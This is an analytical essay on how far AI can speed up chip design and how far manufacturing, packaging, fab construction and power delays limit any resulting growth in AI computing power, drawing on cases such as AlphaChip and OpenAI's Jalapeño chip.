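Cheng and colleagues have since repeated their tests. They used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, raised the number of programs collecting experience to 256, doubled the recommended length of training and added more modern test chips. They also finished each layout with a commercial tool so they could measure its speed, power and area instead of estimating them. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with much less computing power.

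This answers most of Google's objections, but outsiders can't repeat Google's internal tests because the TPU designs and some of the training data are secret. The computer scientist Patrick Madden told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip works as claimed, Google could run the public tests itself. *Nature* investigated the original paper and upheld it, but Igor Markov, another critic, told DCD that none of the major concerns had been addressed. Both sides have commercial interests. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and members of the AlphaChip team have since founded a chip design company.

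Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are suitable for a very expensive product, but weaker evidence that they are better than the alternatives. The dispute matters less for how fast chips can be designed, because if the critics are right, an older and cheaper program can already do this step well.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves code. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

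Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to the code for an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. AlphaEvolve found some bits that the circuit didn't need, and the TPU's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked without them. The software that turns code into gates found the same saving independently, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was finding it earlier.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication, which made an important piece of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that this piece had taken about 5% of it. This kind of gain belongs to the software loop rather than the chip technology loop.

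### Jalapeño's nine months

The strongest evidence that whole chip projects are getting shorter is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, a large designer of custom chips, and announced in June that it went "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months" (OpenAI, 2026). The companies believe this is the fastest development of any advanced custom chip.

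*OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers, speaking at the conference in August, said they counted the nine months from the first RTL code. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, so the engineers must have begun the code around February. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) guessed instead that "initial design" meant the point when engineers froze the hardware code, which would make nine months much less impressive.

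The project began earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October 2025 podcast from OpenAI (2025) that the companies had been designing the chip together for about 18 months.

| Starting point | Approximate date | Time to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Broadcom begin working together | April 2024 | 19 months |
| OpenAI starts hiring its chip team | Mid-2024 | 16 months |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | About a year |
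| First RTL code | February 2025 | 9 months |

Jalapeño took about a year from the architecture concept, compared with the two to three years that HotHardware gives as usual. It took 19 months from the start of the partnership, which is within the normal 18 to 24. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had to build a team during that time, while an established chip company would already have had one.

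OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) states in general terms that AI explored different ways to build parts of the chip, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and improved the arithmetic circuits. ServeTheHome reports that engineers were still making major changes on the day they froze the code. Quick feedback makes such late changes possible, because a team can soon find out whether the new version works.

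The published results measure the quality of the chip. Shan and colleagues report that AI made the units that multiply matrices 10% smaller and another group of arithmetic units 8% smaller. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the podcast that human designers could probably have found all the improvements. Experts often said that an idea was already on their list, behind about 20 others that would have taken them another month to get through.

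AI saved some time, but neither company has said how much. All About Circuits reports that Brockman told CNBC the effect on the schedule "was very surprising to us". The June announcement also credits Broadcom's experience in turning designs into working silicon and close cooperation between the hardware and software teams. Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, practical design choices and a very strong team.

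It is also unclear how much of its existing circuitry Broadcom reused, since the companies haven't published a list of reused parts. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed specific knowledge, including about connectivity. The announcement names Broadcom's existing Tomahawk networking chips as part of the system, and Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry across customers' chips to save time. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "blank-slate design", which may be true of the architecture even if Broadcom supplied parts it had already tested.

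Jalapeño shows that a well-funded team with an experienced partner and the AI of 2025 could go from first code to tape-out in nine months. It doesn't show how long the same team would have needed without AI. OpenAI's second chip, already well into development, should be more informative if the company reports its schedule in the same way. The team and the partnership already exist, so better AI would be a likelier explanation for any further large reduction in development time.

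### Design tools and agents

Most chip companies buy their design software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, which together have more than 90% of the market by revenue, according to Huxiu. Their earlier AI tools search for good settings for existing layout and testing software. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* reports that Cadence's tool of this kind, Cerebrus, went from 180 chip projects to more than 1,000 in two years. That shows customers find it useful, though many say only that its results are no worse than tuning by hand.

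In 2026, all three companies introduced agents that carry out longer series of design tasks. In February, Siemens announced a toolkit that writes hardware code, plans verification and helps with debugging. General coding agents such as Claude Code can use it. Cadence announced its ChipStack AI Super Agent for design and verification the same month, according to the references in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). In September, Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a set of seven specialised agents that it planned to make generally available by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Two days later, Synopsys and OpenAI announced plans for GPT-Synopsys, a model that will learn to operate Synopsys's tools, read their results and revise the design.

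Downing (2026) compares the three companies in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* and notes that their agents still rely on older software to check their work. An agent can propose a circuit, but that software simulates it and checks its timing. This makes the agents' work easier to trust, but the agents have to wait for the software to run.

Start-ups make bolder claims. Ricursive, founded by the AlphaChip team, wants to use AI to design custom chips for other companies. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation. In September, Cognichip launched a system that it says can turn a specification into verified hardware code and cut design work from months to days. ChipAgents, which sells agents for writing and verifying RTL, says more than 120 semiconductor companies have deployed them.

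There is little independent evidence for any of these products. The table includes AlphaChip and Jalapeño for comparison.

| Tool | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys DSO.ai, for layout | 12% faster chip, 25% less power, 5% less area | Samsung, a customer |
| Cadence Cerebrus, for layout | 5% less area, 6% less power, over 50% higher productivity | MediaTek, a customer |
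| Synopsys VSO.ai, for verification | 10 times fewer gaps in testing, 30% higher productivity | Renesas, a customer |
| Cognichip's system | Months of design work reduced to days | The vendor |
| OpenAI's models, on Jalapeño | 8–10% less area for some components | The developer |
| AlphaChip | Worse than simulated annealing and human experts | Cheng and colleagues, outside researchers |

The customers' figures probably come from the projects that went best, and higher productivity on one task doesn't shorten the whole schedule by the same proportion. Better evidence on the new agents may take a while. Huxiu describes a typical trial in which a team of fewer than ten people uses an agent for 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to expand its use. The AI models behind the agent will be long out of date by then.

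Standard tests give faster answers, but the easy ones can overstate what AI can do. In a 2025 talk, Mark Ren, then a research leader at Nvidia, said that AI passed more than 70% of the problems in VerilogEval, which asks for small pieces of hardware code, but only 10–40% in a test closer to real engineering. Models have improved much since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current ability, but the gap between them is still a good reason to discount high scores on small problems. Researchers have since built harder tests, including one from April 2026 in which agents repair bugs in real hardware projects.

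### What limits a further speed-up

Verification takes so much of the schedule that speeding up the other stages has a limited effect. Suppose a 24-month project spends 13 months on RTL and verification and 11 on other work. If AI did the other work instantly, the project would still take 13 months. If AI instead made RTL and verification ten times faster, the project would take 12.3 months. To cut that to about five months, AI would also have to make the other work three times faster.

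Better AI should help a lot with the human part of verification, because much of it consists of writing tests, reading logs and tracing errors, which AI agents already do for ordinary software. ChipAgents estimates that verification takes about 60% of engineers' time and writing RTL another 25%, though the company sells tools for both and so has a reason to choose high figures.

If a model misreads a specification and uses the same misreading to write both the circuit and the tests, the circuit will pass despite the error. This risk could apply to Cognichip's system, which the company describes as "self-verified". Independent tests written by people or a different model reduce the risk but use up some of the time saved.

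The computer's part of verification is harder to shorten. If a simulator runs a large design at 1,000 clock ticks a second, simulating one second of a chip that runs at two billion ticks a second takes 23 days. Special-purpose machines are much faster, and companies can run many tests at once. AI can also choose tests that are more likely to find bugs. But all of this takes computing power, which an AI company in the middle of a software explosion would be short of.

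Good training data is scarce because chip companies don't share their best designs or their records of what went wrong. OpenAI's partnership with Synopsys gives it access to design tools, but Huxiu points out that chip companies own most of the design experience and the results from finished chips. Cognichip partly makes up for this by generating synthetic examples. It told Tom's Hardware that it has more than ten million training samples, some synthetic and others made by its own engineers (*Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*).

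Smarter general models may also need less of this private data. ChipNeMo, a model Nvidia trained for chip design, scored 43% on a test of writing RTL, while GPT-4, a general model, scored 60%. This suggests that general ability can make up for a lack of specialist data, at least on short problems, though Nvidia's data may still have helped, since ChipNeMo started from a weaker model. An AI company that designs its own chips also collects such data with every generation.

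The third constraint is slow feedback from physical layout. A circuit that looks better when software first turns it into gates may be worse once the wires are in place, and Huxiu reports that finding out can take days. An agent that needs 100 consecutive rounds of two days each would take more than six months, however fast it thinks. AI could reduce the number of rounds by trying many versions in parallel and by learning to predict the final result. But predictions can be wrong, and one criticism of AlphaChip is that layouts with better estimated scores don't always make better chips.

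Engineers will therefore still want to run the full analysis before sending a design to the factory. An error that gets that far can delay a chip by months and cost more than $10 million, according to Huxiu. Goldie and colleagues recall that even at Google, it took a long time to persuade the TPU team to use AlphaChip's layouts after they had begun to beat human ones on the usual measures. Engineers might come to trust more capable AI faster, but a company gains little by skipping a week of checks if a mistake would delay its chip by several months.

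## From a new chip design to more computing power

A finished chip design adds no computing power until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. For an advanced AI chip, these steps usually take a year or more, which limits how much an AI company can gain by designing chips faster.

### After tape-out

The first step is to make the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. The factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the chip. For each of the dozens of layers in an advanced chip, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, print the mask's pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the material below and add new material.

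ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, says manufacturing takes from 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the chip's complexity. Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, reports that a wafer of 2-nanometre (nm) chips, the newest in production, typically takes 120 days. That figure comes from Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that plans to compete on speed and so has a reason to make other fabs look slow. Kazunari Ishimaru of Rapidus says an advanced wafer takes nearly six months, and that it takes about three years to bring a specialised AI chip from concept to shipping.

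During packaging, machines cut the wafer into separate chips and mount them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA.

If testing reveals a mistake in the design, engineers have to correct it, order new masks and send new wafers through the fab, which can take another four months or more. They can save some of this time if the mistake affects only the wiring in the upper layers, because fabs can set aside part-finished wafers for such repairs.

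Even when the design is correct, many of the first chips fail because of tiny manufacturing defects. Engineers adjust the process until the yield, the share of chips that work, is high enough for commercial sale. Reaching that yield now takes about a year from tape-out for advanced chips, compared with three to six months for older types, according to Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. That year includes making the masks, processing the first wafers and testing them.

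The fab can then mass-produce the chip, and the owner installs the chips in a data centre. Installation time depends mostly on whether a building with enough electricity is ready. In January 2026, TSMC's management said the largest cloud companies had planned their power supplies five to six years earlier, according to StatementDog's *TSMC Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

### Shortages in 2026

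In 2026, chip companies also had to compete for manufacturing capacity. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of TSMC's advanced capacity.

Packaging was a particular problem. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei said it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing packaging method because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that the industry expects TSMC to reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, but that new packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20%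 CoWoS price increase* gives a similar wait of up to eight months.

High-bandwidth memory is scarce too, and Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, expects the shortage to last. A company that has processors but not this memory can't finish the product. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that, according to the International Energy Agency's November outlook, slow grid connections and a shortage of power equipment are also holding back data centres.

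TSMC still considered its own output a tighter limit than electricity. *TSMC sees no sign of slowing chip demand* (Park, 2026) reports that by October the company had sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and construction sites, and that it concluded demand for chips would exceed supply by even more in 2027. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, but it is also spending $60–64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, so it would lose a lot of money if it were wrong.

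New fabs will take years to relieve the shortage. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it takes two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to bring it up to full production. Construction of TSMC's second fab in Arizona was complete by April 2026, but volume production will begin only in the third quarter of 2027. Zhang (2026), in *TSMC's earnings call*, reports that TSMC had already moved the start of production to an earlier date. Converting machines in an existing fab is quicker, and TSMC is doing this to make more 3 nm chips, but it reduces the company's capacity for older chips.

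Rapidus has built its first fab unusually quickly. According to Converge Digest, it broke ground in September 2023, started its first wafers in June 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. Even if it meets that target, mass production will start more than three years after construction began.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From tape-out to a commercial yield on an advanced process | About a year | Futurum Group |
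| Processing a 2 nm wafer | 120 days | van Gerven |
| Final assembly and testing | 4–8 weeks | ECIA |
| Delivery of new packaging equipment | At least 7–9 months | Chen |
| Planning power for data centres | 5–6 years ahead | StatementDog |
| Building a fab | 2–3 years | TSMC |
| Bringing a new fab up to full production | 1–2 years | TSMC |
| Developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and ramping it up | 5–7 years | TSMC |

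### How much time faster design would save

Suppose design takes *D* months and the later steps take *M* months. If AI makes design *s* times as fast, the whole process takes:

total time = *D*/*s* + *M*

The calculation below sets *D* to 18 months, the lower end of the usual range. *M* is less certain, so the table uses three values:

- **6 months:** The first wafers are good enough to use. They take four months in the fab and up to two in packaging and testing.
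- **12 months:** The chip takes a year from tape-out to reach a commercial yield, and the company uses the chips it has made by then.
- **18 months:** After that year, the company waits another six months for the first large batch. This also fits Ishimaru's three years from concept to shipment, if design takes half of them.

| Speed-up of design (*s*) | Total if *M* is 6 months | Total if *M* is 12 months | Total if *M* is 18 months |
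|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 30 months | 36 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 10 times | 7.8 months | 13.8 months | 19.8 months |
| 100 times | 6.2 months | 12.2 months | 18.2 months |
| Instant design | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Doubling the speed of design saves nine months. Going from 10 times to 100 times the original speed saves only seven more weeks, and making design instant after that saves about five days. If *M* is 18 months, even instant design only halves the total. OpenAI took nine months on Jalapeño, counted from the first code, so the best teams may already be near the second row, and much of the possible saving may come before AI fully automates chip design.

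These totals leave out installation and the wait for scarce capacity, and the six-month total also leaves out mask-making. However, a company doesn't have to finish one chip before it starts the next. With very fast design, it could send a new chip to the fab every month and, after the first wait, get a new chip back every month. But each chip's design would be at least six to 18 months old, and engineers would have sent many later designs to the fab before they could learn from mistakes in the first one.

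### Which of the later steps AI could shorten

A wafer probably spends much of its time in the fab waiting. Van Gerven reports that Rapidus promises to process ordinary wafers in 50 days and urgent ones in 15. If the machines can finish a wafer in 15 days, processing needs at most an eighth of the usual 120 days.

Some of the waiting happens because certain machines process many wafers at once. The first wafers to arrive wait for the batch to fill, and then the whole batch reaches the next machine together and forms a queue. Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually at every step. Ishimaru presented a simulation in which single-wafer processing shortens the cycle by 40–60%. A cut from 120 days to 50 would be 58%, which is within that range. But the simulation comes from a paper published in 2000, and Rapidus has not yet started mass production.

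Processing wafers individually also reduces the number of wafers some machines can get through and requires more complex and expensive equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. A fab might therefore deliver its first chips sooner but produce fewer chips per machine.

Busy fabs face a similar choice between speed and output. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where *u* is the share of the time that a machine is in use:

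average wait = *u*/(1 – *u*) × processing time

If the machine is busy 80% of the time, a wafer waits four times its processing time. At 95%, it waits 19 times its processing time. A fab could shorten the wait by leaving machines idle more often, but it would then make fewer wafers, which is unattractive during a shortage. The waiting in this model comes entirely from irregular arrivals and processing times, so AI that predicted breakdowns and coordinated the machines better could cut delays while keeping the machines busy.

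AI could also help engineers reach a commercial yield sooner. According to Futurum Group, Rapidus wants to cut the time this takes from about a year to three to six months, partly by processing wafers one at a time, which gives engineers more chances to measure the results and adjust the process. AI is well suited to finding patterns in such measurements. Accurate simulations could reduce the number of test wafers needed, but engineers would still need some to find errors in the simulations.

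If Rapidus met both targets, *M* would be about 6 to 9.5 months: three to six months to reach a commercial yield, 50 days to process the first large batch, and four to eight weeks for packaging and testing. With very fast design, that would allow between one and two full rounds of chip improvement a year.

Faster planning does little to speed up the delivery of equipment that another company hasn't built yet. TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, but by October it said chipmaking equipment was in tight supply. Better forecasts would help TSMC order machines earlier, but they wouldn't speed up an order it had already placed. The same is true of memory and grid connections. Power is less of an obstacle for a company that replaces old chips with more efficient ones, since the new chips can do more computation with the site's existing electricity supply.

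### Software gains during one chip cycle

If design took no time, the shortest possible cycle in the last column of the table would be 18 months. Over that period, software that becomes 3 times as efficient each year would become about 5 times as efficient (3<sup>1.5</sup>), and at 10 times a year it would become about 32 times as efficient. Both rates are estimates of recent progress, so neither assumes any speedup from automated research.

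Hardware usually improves much more slowly than software. At the 1.35-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI used when estimating the longest worthwhile training run, chips become about 1.6 times as good in 18 months. The software gain is roughly 3 to 20 times as large.

A new manufacturing process doesn't change this much. TSMC expects to start volume production of its next process, A14, in 2028. A14 chips should use 25–30% less power than its 2 nm chips at the same speed, or run 10–15% faster at the same power. In a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity, the power saving alone would allow about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computation. A better chip architecture could add to that, and architecture is what faster design can influence most directly.

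New software also spreads faster than a new chip design. A company can install an improved program on every chip it owns, while a new design only affects chips that a fab has yet to make. Suppose a company owns a million chips and can get 200,000 more in the next six months. If the new chips have the old design, its computing power grows by 20%. If they are twice as fast, it grows by 40%, which gives the company only about 17% more computing power than it would have with the old design. New chips that are ten times as fast would give it 2.5 times as much as the old design.

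These comparisons understate the value of hardware if software research is short of compute for experiments. Extra chips could then restart stalled progress and might also make existing algorithms more effective, because some of the best ones work better at large scale. In that case, a company might have millions of capable AI researchers and still have to wait a year for its next big increase in computing power.

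### Forethought's estimates for the chip loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, estimated how long each feedback loop's delays are, how likely the loop is to sustain acceleration by itself, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
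| Software | Training new models: months | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Putting new technology into fabs: months. Making the new chips: many months | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building fabs: years | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. These figures are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The loops most likely to accelerate also have the longest delays.

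The 65% for chip technology rests mainly on how much past research has achieved. Forethought estimates that each time total research on computer hardware doubled, the computation that a dollar could buy doubled about five times, a 32-fold gain. That makes *r* about 5 for hardware, but Forethought adjusts it in several steps:

1. AI would replace people's thinking, which Forethought assumes is 60% of the effort that goes into hardware research. This lowers *r* to about 3.
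2. Better chips can run smarter models as well as more copies, which doubles *r* to about 6.
3. Researchers will have used up some of the easier ideas, which lowers it to about 4.
4. Some experts think that the present kind of chip is approaching its limits. Forethought lowers *r* further for this reason but gives no figure, and still expects it to be comfortably above 1.

The first adjustment could easily be too small. The rest of the effort includes equipment and physical experiments, and taking 60% of 5 assumes that extra thinking can partly replace them. If it can't, hardware research would hit a limit similar to the one that scarce compute for experiments could place on software research. But *r* starts so far above 1 that a moderate error in this adjustment wouldn't reverse the conclusion.

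Time is a bigger problem, because *r* compares progress with research effort but doesn't include how long a result takes to reach the chips in a data centre. At 1.35-fold a year, five doublings take about 11 and a half years, long enough for many designs to pass through the fabs. If AI did the same amount of research in a month, a company might have plans for a chip 32 times as good, but the chips would still have to be made.

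Some of the research would be slow too. Engineers developing a new manufacturing process need to run experiments on test wafers, though an experiment doesn't always take a full production cycle. Converge Digest reports that Rapidus had successful results from its first 2 nm transistors 12 days after the first wafers entered the fab. A hundred 12-day experiments, each depending on the last, would still take more than three years. AI could shorten this by running more experiments in parallel and choosing them better.

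The current kind of chip allows only about two of the six orders of magnitude of improvement in chip technology. To get the rest, engineers would have to approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit. That probably means new materials and machines as well as new circuit designs. TSMC currently needs five to seven years to take a new process from development to high-volume production.

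Forethought argues that if robots can do all the work of building chip fabs and other robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both in the same time. Each doubling would then take as long as the last, or less if the robots also improve. Minerals might become harder to extract, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

This loop would start very slowly. According to Park, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. At 7% a year, capacity would double about every ten years, and growing by five orders of magnitude takes almost 17 doublings. TSMC is now concentrating its expansion on advanced chips, so the capacity that matters for AI should grow faster than the total. Still, the loop could have little effect in its first few years, even if it is very likely to accelerate eventually.

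Forethought points out that physics doesn't require today's delays. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a small brain, so some kind of computing machinery can be reproduced that quickly. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, as Forethought acknowledges, and no one knows how to build a chip factory that copies itself. The example helps in thinking about how fast production could eventually become, but the first automated factories would have to come from the existing supply chain.

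### A singularity within six years

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Growth in their model becomes explosive if feedback between research sectors and feedback through the wider economy are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This can happen even while there are tasks AI can't do, if automation spreads quickly enough. The simulation shows that automating a fairly small share of work outside software could have a large effect, because the feedback loops reinforce one another.

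In growth models of this kind, a discovery usually raises productivity as soon as someone makes it. With real factories, six years is enough for only two full chip cycles at the present three years each, or four if design is instant and the later steps take 18 months. It is enough time to build a fab and bring it to full production once, or perhaps twice in quick succession. A new manufacturing process started at the beginning of the six years might not reach high volume by the end. If AI does only 5% of the work outside software, construction companies and equipment makers would still depend mostly on people, so there is little reason to expect these delays to shrink much in the early years.

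Computing power therefore can't realistically become infinite by a particular date, as a literal singularity would require, since Ord proved that this would need rounds of improvement whose length shrinks towards zero. Very rapid growth is easier to reconcile with the delays. If AI made chips four times as good in each of four 18-month cycles, they would improve 256-fold in six years, compared with about 6-fold at the usual rate. Ordinary hardware progress would take more than 18 years to achieve the same improvement. Software could improve much more in those six years, because new software doesn't have to be manufactured in a fab.

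Forethought describes three ways the loops might combine. In its gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, so growth begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as AI and robots expand chip production. In the bumpy scenario, software improves by about three orders of magnitude before slowing, and hardware later brings a second acceleration. In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the hardware delays before progress slows noticeably.

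Manufacturing times matter most in the gradual and bumpy scenarios, which would give other companies and governments years to notice what was happening. It would also be harder for one company to act alone, because it would need chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. Those suppliers could sell to its competitors, and their governments could block sales to the company. In the rapid scenario, a company could get very far ahead using only the chips it already had, and by the time it needed new ones, it would have much more capable AI to help it get them.
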